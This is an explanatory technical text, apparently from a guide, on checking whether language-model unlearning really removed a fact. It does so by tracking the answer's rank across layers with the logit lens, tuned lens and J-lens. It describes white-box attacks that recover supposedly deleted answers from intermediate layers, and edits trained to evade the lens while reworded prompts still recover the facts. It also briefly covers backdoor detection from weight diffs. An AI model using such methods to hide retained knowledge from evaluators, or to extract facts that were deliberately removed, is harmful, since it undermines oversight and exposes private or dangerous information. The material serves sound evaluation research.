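Comparison with a retain model rules out guessing, but developers often can't produce one. Training it is expensive and requires the training data, and *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that it can be hard to trace a behaviour to particular documents. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained model for comparison, while RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, does not. WMDP doesn't specify which training data to remove.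 Some later studies use TOFU but leave out its retrained model.

Replacing or removing the subject shows how much of the rank comes from the rest of the prompt. If "Paris" ranks 30th after "The Colosseum is in the city of", then ranking 30th after the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower isn't evidence that the model knows the tower's location. Replacement is usually better than removal, because removal leaves an odd or vague sentence ("The tower is in the city of"). Several replacements are better than one, and none should have Paris as its answer.

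Another possibility is that the model predicts only that a city should follow. To check this, the evaluator records the ranks of " Paris" and of wrong answers of the same type, such as " Rome", " London" and " Berlin", at every layer. The wrong answers should be about as common as the correct one and have the same number of tokens. Including a close alternative such as " Lyon" is useful because a model might have kept the country and lost the city. Some unlearning methods raise the probability of particular wrong answers, so the list should be long enough that one such answer doesn't determine the result.

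Facts outside the forget set reveal general damage. If their correct answers also rank lower after unlearning, the model has become worse at recall overall, and a low rank for "Paris" doesn't show that unlearning removed this fact in particular. Random facts alone can miss damage to neighbouring facts, which share the relation and the answer with the deleted one. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to minimise an answer's probability on CounterFact, accuracy changed by only 0.7 points on random facts but by 8.7 on neighbouring ones. If "Paris" also ranks much lower for the Louvre, the edit may have suppressed the word without removing the tower's location.

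Other facts about the same subject can show whether forgetting spreads beyond the forget set. After Kim and colleagues unlearned some facts about their invented authors, the model's performance on the remaining facts about those authors declined only as much as its performance on facts about unrelated authors. An evaluator who assumes that forgetting spreads across a subject, and so tests a fact that the forget set omitted, may be testing something that nobody tried to remove.

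### When there is no retain model

If the model learned the fact in fine-tuning, the version from before fine-tuning is a good approximation of a model that never learned it. For a recent event, an older model from the same family may work if it uses the same tokeniser, although other differences between the versions will also affect the ranks.

For an old and famous fact, one can prompt the original model with an invented subject. For example, "The Marvallon Tower is in the city of" shows what a working model predicts for a tower that was not in its training data. The invented name should sound French, as "Eiffel" does. This baseline is weaker than a retain model, which would still have learned whatever the remaining training data implied about the Eiffel Tower.

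Lee and colleagues tested their patching score without a retain model by leaving out the step that uses one and ranking 150 unlearned models by the remaining measurements. The order was almost the same as with the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scale from intact to erased was lost. This result concerns patching and doesn't automatically carry over to ranks from the logit lens, but the same kind of limit seems likely there. Without a retain model, an evaluator could say that one unlearned model keeps "Paris" nearer the top than another does, but not that either has reached real ignorance.

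### Paraphrases and other languages

Testing with a single prompt can be misleading because unlearning may suppress the answer only for that wording. Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J to give an empty response to one phrasing, then sampled replies to automatic rewordings. They recovered 29% of the answers within 20 attempts. Including paraphrases in the edit protected against those paraphrases but not others. The test prompts should therefore be ones the unlearning method never trained on.

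About five paraphrases per fact is a workable number. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses five templates for each relation, ranging from "{subj} was born in the {obj}" to "By century, {subj} entered the world in the {obj}". All of them end with the answer, as they must for a rank test. Each paraphrase also has to pass the check on the original model, or a failure caused by awkward wording will look like forgetting.

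The same applies to each language. *X-FACTR* points out that some names have no translation in some languages, and token boundaries can change. If a tokeniser splits the Italian "Parigi" into " Par" and "igi", the first token also fits Parma. Intermediate layers also may not favour the language of the prompt. To handle this, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the answer's probability over synonyms in 13 languages at each layer, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. In a rank test with an Italian prompt, the evaluator can record the ranks of both " Paris" and the Italian form. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) ranks the answer choices separately for each prompt language and measures how well the rankings agree, which preserves differences that an overall average would hide.

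Averaging raw ranks is misleading because one bad prompt can dominate the mean. Suppose five paraphrases put "Paris" at ranks 3, 8, 15, 900 and 12,000 at some layer. The mean is 2,585, but the median is 15. Rohweder and colleagues take the median of the base-10 logarithm of the rank, which is convenient for plotting because each unit is a tenfold change in rank.

The best rank, here 3, is also worth reporting because someone trying to recover the fact needs only one prompt that works. But the best of five will be better than a typical rank in any model, so it must be compared with the best of five in the retain model or its substitute. The five prompts count as one fact when calculating error bars. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* follows this principle by resampling whole authors instead of single texts.

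### A specification for one fact

The thresholds and examples below are one reasonable set of choices for the Eiffel Tower.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
| Main prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with no space at the end |
| Check on the original model | Correct greedy reply to all five English prompts, and to at least 9 of 10 samples from the main prompt |
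| Answer token | " Paris", with the space and the capital; confirm that it is one token |
| Read position | "of", the last prompt token, after every layer |
| Paraphrases | "The Eiffel Tower was built in the city of"; "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is"; "To see the Eiffel Tower, tourists travel to the city of"; "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in the city of" |
| Other language | Italian: "La Torre Eiffel si trova nella città di", ranking the first distinctive token of " Parigi" and also " Paris" |
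| Original model | All prompts, read at the same positions |
| Retain model | None exists; use the original model on ten invented French-sounding towers, such as "The Marvallon Tower" |
| Subject removed | "The tower is in the city of" |
| Subject replaced | The Colosseum, the Brandenburg Gate and the Space Needle, still ranking " Paris" |
| Wrong answers | " Rome", " London", " Berlin", " Madrid", " Vienna", " Lyon" |
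| Neighbouring fact | "The Louvre is in the city of", ranking " Paris" |
| Same subject, other fact | "The Eiffel Tower is made mostly of", ranking " iron" |
| Unrelated facts | 100 random facts that the original model knows |
| Summary | Median and best log rank over the five English prompts at each layer; Italian reported separately |

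## Computing the answer's rank at every layer

Once the evaluator has settled the prompt, the answer token and the reading position, the calculation itself is short. The evaluator runs the model once on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the hidden state h(l) at "of" after every layer l. Each saved state then goes through three steps:

1. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding W to get the logits: z(l) = W · Norm(h(l)).
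2. Find the logit of the answer token, " Paris".
3. Count the tokens with a larger logit and add one:

rank(l) = 1 + #{ j : z(l, j) > z(l, Paris) }

The # sign stands for "the number of". Listing the result for each layer in order gives the rank profile.

At the last layer, the calculation must reproduce the model's real logits, which is a good check on the code. For example, some libraries return the last hidden state already normalised, and code that normalises it again will usually fail this check. Number formats can also distort ranks. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so many tokens can tie, and the formula gives every tied token the best place in the tie. Computing the logits in 32 bits avoids most of these ties.

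### The logit lens

This way of reading a hidden state is called the logit lens, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). GPT-2 turns its final layer's vector into a distribution over 50,257 tokens, and nostalgebraist applied the same step to the vectors from earlier layers. The first layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network, the token that GPT-2 would finally predict was often near the top of the ranking, and later layers mostly refined the order.

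One of the exceptions was a text that repeated a phrase about plasma. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers.

The rank plots in that post tracked the token that ranked first in the model's final output. In an unlearned model, that token may begin a refusal, so a test for a hidden fact has to track the correct answer's rank instead.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but applying the unembedding to the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless results. Ordinary training makes this less likely because each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing to learn, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only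 tendencies, and Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, warns that a poor logit-lens result does not show that the answer can't be decoded from that layer.

### A worked example with five tokens

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of five tokens. Its unembedding has one vector for each token: Paris (2, 0), London (1.5, 0.5), Rome (1, −1), "the" (0, 1) and "unknown" (−1, 2). This example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple, so a token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. For Paris in the middle state (2, 0.5), the logit is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 4.

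| Hidden state | Paris | London | Rome | "the" | "unknown" | Rank of Paris | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 0.115 |
| Middle (2, 0.5) | 4 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Final (−0.5, 2) | −1 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.004 |

The rank profile of Paris is 4, 1, 4. Paris ranks first in the middle of the network but drops back to fourth by the output, where "unknown" has 91% of the probability. A test of the output alone would record only the last rank. The original rank plots tracked the model's final prediction, which here is "unknown". Its profile would be 1, 5, 1, which would not show where Paris ranked.

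The first and last ranks are equal, but Paris's probability differs between them by a factor of about 31. In the early state, Paris is not far behind the three tokens above it, while in the final state it is 5.5 logits behind the top token. Rank counts only how many tokens are ahead, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Normalising each state by dividing it by its root mean square, as many models do, changes the probabilities of Paris to about 0.08, 0.53 and 0.02. Like a change of temperature, it leaves the ranks at 4, 1 and 4. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and some subtract the mean, so leaving out the real normalisation can change the ranks.

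### Rank, probability and logit difference

Probability reflects how far the answer's logit is from the others, which rank ignores, but it also depends on the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose unlearning only adds 3 to the logit of "unknown" in the early state. The probability of Paris falls from 0.115 to 0.012, but its logit doesn't change and its rank stays at 4. Rank is therefore better for testing whether a refusal has merely moved ahead of the answer.

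An answer can also rank high when its probability is small. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logit lens to inspect unlearned models and treats probabilities of 1.50% for English and 1.18% for Hindi as near zero. However, a token with probability p can't rank below 1/p, because every token above it has a probability of at least p and the probabilities sum to 1. An answer with a probability of 1.5% is therefore 66th at worst, which is within the top 0.1% of a vocabulary of 100,000. The paper's figures summarise many questions, so most answers may still rank much lower.

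Log-probability spreads these small values out. For the three toy states it is −2.16, −0.46 and −5.60, and the gap of 3.4 between the first and the last corresponds to the thirtyfold difference in probability. It works well for comparing an unlearned model with a retain model, and Lee and colleagues used it for their erasure scores. It has the same weakness as probability when a refusal becomes more likely.

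A logit difference compares the answer with one chosen rival and leaves out all other tokens. Paris minus London gives −0.4, 0.75 and −1.25. The middle value means Paris is e^0.75, or about 2.1, times as probable as London in that state. A refusal doesn't affect this comparison, but the choice of rival does. Paris minus Rome gives 1.2, 2.5 and 1.5, so Paris is ahead of Rome throughout and further ahead at the end than at the start. An evaluator who used only Rome might conclude that the last layer had little effect on Paris. Averaging the difference over the specification's list of wrong answers makes this mistake less likely.

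These measures take almost no extra compute once the logits are available. A reasonable choice is to report rank as the main result, with the log-probability and the average logit difference beside it.

### Four options or the whole vocabulary

Some papers report a "rank" that counts only the answer options. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and ranked only the four option letters at each layer. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answering common-sense questions, the correct letter ranked first 26% of the time before layer 25 and 87% of the time after it. The average rank of the letter the model eventually chose went from 2.42 to 1.01.

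If four answer options are ranked at random, the correct one comes first 25% of the time and has an average rank of 2.5. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a randomly ranked token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming first and an average rank of about 50,000. Ranking first among four options is therefore weak evidence about any single fact, though a rate well above 25% over many questions is strong evidence. The correct answer can also rank first among the four options and have almost any rank in the full vocabulary.

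Ranking the answer only against a short list of candidates leaves out tokens that matter in unlearning. Among the three cities in the toy example, Paris ranks 2, 1, 2, but this ranking omits the refusal that decides the output. Ranking over the full vocabulary includes the refusal, but a multiple-choice prompt can bring all four answer letters near the top whether or not the model knows the answer. Ranking " Paris" both in the full vocabulary and among a list of other cities addresses both problems.

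### Summarising many facts

A test of 100 facts in a 32-layer model produces 3,200 ranks, and different ways of summarizing them can lead to opposite conclusions. The following table shows three invented sets of ten answers, all read at one layer.

| Ranks of the ten answers | Mean rank | Median rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Share in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 5, one at 60,000 | 6,004.5 | 5 | 0.18 | 90% |
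| All ten at 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0% |
| One at 1, nine at 20,000 | 18,000.1 | 20,000 | 0.10 | 10% |

One answer ranked far down the list distorts the mean across facts just as it does across paraphrases, and here it gives the first set a worse mean rank than the second. A move from rank 50,001 to 50,500 changes the mean as much as a move from 1 to 500. The mean also depends on vocabulary size, which can be several times larger in one model than in another.

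The median describes a typical fact and ignores outliers, which is a problem if the outlier is the fact that leaked. In the third set, the model ranks one answer first, but the median does not show this. The share in the top k includes that answer and is easy to explain, but its value depends on k. At k = 10, an answer that moves from 11th to 90,000th does not change the share. Mean reciprocal rank avoids a fixed cut-off but gives most of its weight to the first few places. For a forget set that contains dangerous or private facts, reporting the share in the top k at two or three values of k, along with the median, preserves the most information.

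### Summarising many layers

The best rank over layers, which is the smallest number in the profile, suits a test for hidden facts because the answer may rank near the top at only a few layers. But taking the best of many ranks, like taking the best of several paraphrases, makes the result look stronger than it is. If a token's rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, its best rank in a vocabulary of 100,000 would average about 3,000, compared with 50,000 at any one layer. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring hidden states are similar, but any comparison still has to use the best rank over the same layers. The test should leave out the last layer, since it is the model's output and an output-level test already covers it.

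The order of summarising across layers and across facts also matters. Suppose each of three facts has rank 5 at a different one of three layers and rank 900 at the other two. The median across facts is 900 at every layer, so a plot of medians would be flat, even though each fact reaches rank 5 somewhere. Taking the best rank for each fact first, then the median across facts, gives 5. Plotting the median at each layer shows where in the network most answers appear.

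Other summaries describe when a prediction settles. Kongmanee measures the gap between the layer at which the correct token first reaches the top and the layer after which it stays there. In an unlearned model the correct token may never stay at the top, so the gap is undefined in the cases of interest. The best rank, the layer where it occurs, and the rank at the output describe the toy profile better.

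### Reading a single layer's contribution

Applying the lens to a layer's hidden state shows what the model has accumulated up to that layer, while applying it to the layer's attention output a(l) or MLP output m(l) alone shows which tokens that component promotes.

In the toy example, the change from the middle state to the final state is (−2.5, 1.5). Read alone, this vector gives Paris a logit of −5 and ranks it last of the five tokens, with "unknown" first. If attention contributed (0.5, 0) and the MLP contributed (−3, 1.5), Paris ranks first in attention's contribution and last in the MLP's. The running totals show only that Paris fell at this layer, while the separate readings show that attention still promoted Paris and the MLP cancelled that effect.

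Without normalisation, the logits of the parts add up to the logit of the whole. Paris had a logit of 4 in the middle state and the update adds −5, so the result is −1. Ranks don't add up this way. In a real model, the logits add up only if the evaluator scales every part by the factor that the normalisation uses for the whole state. Normalising each part separately makes a tiny contribution look as decisive as a large one.

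A poor rank in one component's output is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. The MLP at layer 20 may add nothing about Paris because attention at layer 18 already added that information. To test whether the answer remains in the hidden state, the evaluator should rank it using the full state, then use the individual components' outputs to find which component moved the answer up or down the ranking.

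Papers don't always specify which of these they used to compute the rank. The unlearning method *REVS* (2024) computes a token's rank from the output of an MLP, then edits that MLP's weights until the sensitive token drops to a chosen rank. Ranking the token from the same MLP outputs afterwards would mostly confirm that the edit had met its target. *TULIP* (2026) uses the logit lens to estimate, for each input, the layer by which the answer has formed, and applies its unlearning objective there. When a method has relied on the lens, a second decoder provides a more independent test.

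### The tuned lens

The decoder turns a hidden state into logits. The simplest decoder is the plain logit lens, which leaves out the effect of the remaining layers. Suppose the later layers in the toy model rotate every vector clockwise by a quarter-turn. The early state (0.2, 1) would become (1, −0.2), which gives Paris a logit of 2 and ranks it first. The plain lens decodes the early state without the rotation and ranks Paris 4th.

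Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct for such changes with a fitted map at each layer:

z(l) = W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The matrix A(l) can rotate and stretch the state, and the vector b(l) shifts it. Together they form an affine map. W and the normalisation remain those of the model. To fit A(l) and b(l), the tuned lens minimises the average of

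KL(p_final ‖ p_lens) = Σ p_final(i) · log( p_final(i) / p_lens(i) )

over ordinary text. This quantity is zero when the lens gives the same distribution as the model's last layer and grows as the two diverge. No correct answers enter the training, which separates the tuned lens from probes trained on labelled facts.

There is strong evidence that the plain lens needs correcting for some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the averaged output of the last layer. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the last layer did, whatever the prompt. By comparison, the averaged outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token at more than half the layers was often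 just the last token of the input. An answer's rank under such a lens depends heavily on which token the answer is.

The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the next token better. It also seems to use much the same information as the model. When Belrose and colleagues removed individual directions from the hidden states of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89).

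A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which is a problem for testing unlearning because an unlearned model's output lacks the answer. The lens might therefore show the refusal at a layer where the hidden state still favours "Paris". Fitting the lens on general text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Using a tuned lens instead of a plain one doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares how different models respond to parts of a prompt, found no significant difference in its results when it switched from one to the other. That check used 100 prompts and a single training run, and it did not measure the rank of a correct answer.

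### The J-lens

A newer decoder asks how a hidden state affects what the model goes on to write. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of one vector on each coordinate of another. Here the first vector is the hidden state at layer l and position t, and the second is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′:

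J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

The average runs over positions and over a thousand short passages of ordinary text, so that it captures the usual effect of a direction and not its effect in one sentence. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

z(l) = W · Norm(J(l) · h(l))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the plain logit lens.

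Gurnee and colleagues compared the three decoders on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens showed fragments of words until the later layers, where it showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network and mostly missed "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues then scored the decoders on six sets of such prompts by whether the intermediate step ranked near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The J-lens's margin over the logit lens was modest on two sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

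One reason to try the J-lens on unlearned models is that a suppressed answer resembles an unspoken step more than the model's next word. The J-lens ranks mean something slightly different because the average includes later positions. "Paris" near the top suggests that the state makes the model more likely to mention Paris at some point, possibly several words later. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore cautions against reading the J-lens distribution as a prediction of the next token. The readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Like the other two lenses, the J-lens works mainly with single tokens, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

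### How much the decoder changes the result

One small attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. It used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 itself would predict next. In the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested, usually by a wide margin. Its median ranks stayed within about the top 43, while those of the J-lens were in the thousands at early layers. In the next larger model, the J-lens tied with the logit lens at one of 23 layers and did worse at the rest.

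This is poor evidence against the J-lens as a detector of hidden steps. The test fitted the lens on far less text, the models were small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Most importantly, the test scored agreement with the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens the worst of the three by that measure.

A token's rank can depend heavily on the decoder. With identical hidden states, the same token ranked near the top under one lens and thousands of places lower under the other. Leaving the first 32 positions of each passage out of the average used to fit the J-lens improved its typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Subtracting a constant term that favours common tokens changed the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910.

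Results from newer models are less one-sided. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied models that had answered a question correctly and then switched to the majority's wrong answer. Each question had an unstated intermediate step, such as Spain in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Ni and Zou measured how often the correct step was among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated control. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was 0.85 with the J-lens and 0.06 with the logit lens. In a Gemma model, it was 0.24 with the J-lens and 0.05 with the logit lens.

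But without the top-100 threshold, the logit lens did slightly better than the J-lens in Gemma at ranking the right step above the control. The logit lens had ranked the step above the control without placing it in the top 100. So the conclusion that only the J-lens finds the step depended on the threshold, which is a good reason to report the rank of control answers alongside any top-k share.

A lens can also raise the ranks of unrelated tokens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They decoded the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and recorded the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the median rank over layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank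 after they combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many of them. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately for groups of similar hidden states and gives less weight to groups with poor readouts. It improved the combined results in all 12 settings. Because the study decoded weight differences rather than hidden states, its numbers don't carry over to a rank profile, but unrelated tokens may well recur across layers there too.

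### The original model's decoder or the unlearned model's

An evaluator can decode the unlearned model's hidden states with the normalisation and unembedding weights of either the unlearned model or the original. The unlearned model's weights show how its own output layer would rank the answer from each layer's state, and the rank at the final layer is the answer's rank in the model's actual output. The original model's weights show whether the states still match the format in which the fact was once readable. If the unlearning method changed only a few middle layers, the two sets of weights are identical and give the same ranks.

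When the two decoders give different ranks, the comparison can help show what unlearning changed. Suppose unlearning left the toy model's middle state at (2, 0.5) but changed Paris's unembedding vector from (2, 0) to (−1, 0). The unlearned model's own decoder gives Paris a logit of −2 and ranks it last, while the original decoder still ranks it first. Unlearning changed only the decoder here, so anyone with the original model's published weights can undo it.

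If only the unlearned model's own decoder ranks Paris near the top, this suggests that the states and the unembedding have changed together. If neither decoder ranks Paris near the top, the answer may be gone, or it may be in a form that neither can decode.

With a fitted lens, the evaluator must also choose which model to fit its matrices on. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, with Vicuna's own unembedding. It did nearly as well as a lens fitted on Vicuna. On general text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from the model's output, and on conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately trained quirks, likewise uses a J-lens fitted on the original model with the modified model's unembedding, so the lens's last layer agrees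 with the modified model's output by construction. Ni and Zou instead refitted the J-lens for the tuned version of Gemma and kept the base model's lens as a secondary check.

Chat training mostly leaves a model's internal format intact, but unlearning methods such as RMU are designed to disturb it, so the success with Vicuna may not extend to unlearned models. However, a J-lens fitted on the unlearned model includes the average effect of its later layers. If those layers suppress "Paris" everywhere, the lens will suppress it too, and the answer will look absent at layers where it is still present. A J-lens fitted on the original model applies the later layers as they were before unlearning. This is somewhat like activation patching, but with one fixed matrix in place of the real computation. The lens fitted on the original model is usually more useful for testing whether the fact remains.

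An evaluator who tries every combination will probably find one that ranks "Paris" near the top and another that doesn't. The plain lens with the unlearned model's own weights is the natural main result because it involves no fitting. The plain lens with the original weights and a J-lens fitted on the original model are useful secondary results. The evaluator should fix the decoder, the layers and the value of k before the test. Ni and Zou did this by choosing their settings on a separate set of facts. They had planned to use the top 10 tokens, but no layers in their first model met that threshold, so they changed it to the top 100 before looking at any test facts.

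## What layer-by-layer readings of unlearned models have found

In 2023, Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J, a 28-layer model, to delete single facts, then used the logit lens to test whether an attacker with access to the weights could still find the answer in the intermediate layers. They knew of no earlier work that had used the lens to attack models altered to remove information. Researchers have since taken similar readings from other models after other kinds of unlearning. In some of these models, the correct answer ranks near the top until the last layers, while in others it is hardly detectable at any layer.

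### Twenty guesses from the middle layers

Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was among B candidates, so the success rate is the share of facts whose answer is in the candidate set. They give three reasons for allowing several guesses. An attacker may be able to check each guess, as with a password. The attacker may also be able to act on all the guesses at once, for example by harassing someone at every email address on a list. And someone who asked for their work address to be deleted is unlikely to be satisfied if a simple procedure still produces it as one of twenty candidates.

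One candidate set, the top-k set, holds the k most probable tokens at each layer in a chosen group L:

C(top-k) = ⋃ top-k(D(l)), for every l in L

D(l) is the logit lens's distribution after layer l. Each layer contributes k tokens, so B = k × (number of layers), although the set is smaller if a token appears at more than one layer.

The other, the probability-change set, holds the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next:

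C(change) = ⋃ [top-k(D(l+1) − D(l)) ∪ bottom-k(D(l+1) − D(l))], for every l in L

The idea is that a suppressed answer has to gain probability before it can lose any. In the five-token toy model, the probability of Paris rose by 0.51 between the early and middle states, more than that of any other token, and fell by 0.62 between the middle and final states. An answer can enter this set even while other tokens rank above it, as long as its probability changes sharply.

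Patil and colleagues chose their attack settings on 100 separate facts, with B fixed at 20. For GPT-J, the best top-k attack took the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, so it succeeds when the correct answer ranks 4th or better at any of those layers. The best probability-change attack took the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23) and ignored tokens whose probability fell.

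The main test used 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each one, Patil and colleagues used ROME to rewrite a matrix in layer 6 so that the model would output the word "dummy" instead of the answer. By the usual measure, which is based only on the model's output, the edits almost always worked. But the top-k attack recovered 37% of the answers, and the probability-change attack recovered 38%. With a single guess per fact, the probability-change attack succeeded 18% of the time. Allowing more than 20 candidates helped little.

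The top-k attack recovered more answers after MEMIT, which spread the same edit over layers 5 to 7, than after ROME. It recovered 67% of the answers on CounterFact and 89% on 454 facts from zsRE. MEMIT also changed the output less than ROME did, so the higher rates may partly reflect a weaker edit.

In an appendix experiment, Patil and colleagues tried to delete facts with a restricted form of fine-tuning, but with one training objective the model's answers did not change. The top-k attack then succeeded on 99% of CounterFact facts, which gives a baseline for an unedited GPT-J. For nearly every fact the model knows, the correct answer ranks in the top four in at least one of layers 17 to 21. The 37% success rate after ROME therefore means that the edit pushed most answers out of the top four but left a large minority there. The study has no comparable figure for a model that never knew the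 facts, and with 20 candidates some successes will be luck.

### Training against the lens

The attack's success depended heavily on what Patil and colleagues trained the edit to do. The table gives the success rates at B = 20 for ROME on CounterFact. The last column is for an attack that samples answers to reworded prompts without using the hidden states.

| Aim of the edit | Top-k | Probability change | Reworded prompts |
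|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model output a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Make the model output "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Lower the answer's output probability | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Keep the answer out of the top k at intermediate layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Maximise entropy at intermediate layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Teaching the model a false answer left the true one as easy to find as in the unedited model. This may be because the false answers in CounterFact are of the same type as the true ones. An edit that pushes the hidden state towards Rome could also keep other cities near the top. But the same kind of edit on zsRE left only 21% of answers in the top-k set.

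Patil and colleagues designed the last two edits in the table as defences against the lens. The first of these adds a penalty at each defended layer:

max(0, p(answer) − p(k) + m)

Here p(k) is the probability of the kth most probable token and m is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once the answer's probability is at least m below p(k). This defence cut the top-k attack's success rate to 4.4%, but the probability-change attack still succeeded 20.3% of the time. Most answers were no longer among the top-ranked tokens, but the probability of many still rose enough between layers for the second attack to find them.

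The other defence maximises the entropy of the lens's distribution at each layer:

H(l) = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable, so training flattens the distribution until no token stands out. After this training, the top-k attack recovered only 1.7% of answers and the probability-change attack 2.4%. ROME still changed only layer 6, but the training objective covered layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer the two attacks read.

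A rate of 1.7% therefore shows that training met its target, but it is weaker evidence that the facts were gone. Reworded prompts still recovered 28% of them, which is evidence that many remained. The edit kept the lens from detecting the answer for one wording, but the model still gave the answer for others.

The entropy defence also worked less well elsewhere. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the two lens attacks still recovered 34% and 39% of CounterFact answers. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the top-k attack recovered only 6%, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked, but the probability-change attack recovered 41%. The defence held against both attacks on Llama 2 7B (3% and 5%), but the edits there also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 17 points.

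### Three kinds of rank profile

These and later results fit three broad patterns. The invented ranks below show how the rank of "Paris" might change across the layers of a 32-layer model in each case, if the unlearning method changed no weights before layer 9.

| Profile | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20,000 | 900 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Late suppression | 20,000 | 900 | 5 | 60 | 4,000 |
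| Weakening at all layers | 20,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| No change inside | 20,000 | 900 | 3 | 1 | 1 or 4,000 |

In late suppression, the correct answer rises toward the top of the ranking as it did before unlearning, and later layers lower its rank again. In weakening at all layers, it never gets near the top. In the last pattern, every reading before the final layer matches the original model's. The final layer may now cancel the answer, which changes the output, or unlearning may have failed and left the output unchanged.

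All four rows have the same rank at layer 8, as they would in any real model with layers 1 to 8 unchanged. A layer's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the weights up to that layer. If an unlearning method first changes the weights at layer 9, the states after layers 1 to 8 are identical to the original model's. "Weakening at all layers" can therefore only mean all layers from the first change onwards. If an evaluator finds a difference before that point, either the two runs used different decoders or the code has a bug.

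Few studies report the ranks needed to fill in such a table. Patil and colleagues measured whether the answer was in the top k, and others measured probability or multiple-choice accuracy, so matching their results to a profile takes some interpretation. The answers that the lens attacks recovered after the "dummy" edit fit late suppression, because they were in the top four at a middle layer but absent from the output. After the entropy defence with ROME, the readings look like weakening at all the layers tested.

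### A model that forgets on request

The clearest example of late suppression comes from a model that must still hold the fact. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to forget whatever word appears between two special markers in the prompt. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if the marked word is "Paris" but answer normally if it is "Japan". Both replies come from the same weights, so training can't have erased the tower's location. This makes the model a good check on the lens, because a reading that doesn't find "Paris" has missed a fact that is certainly present.

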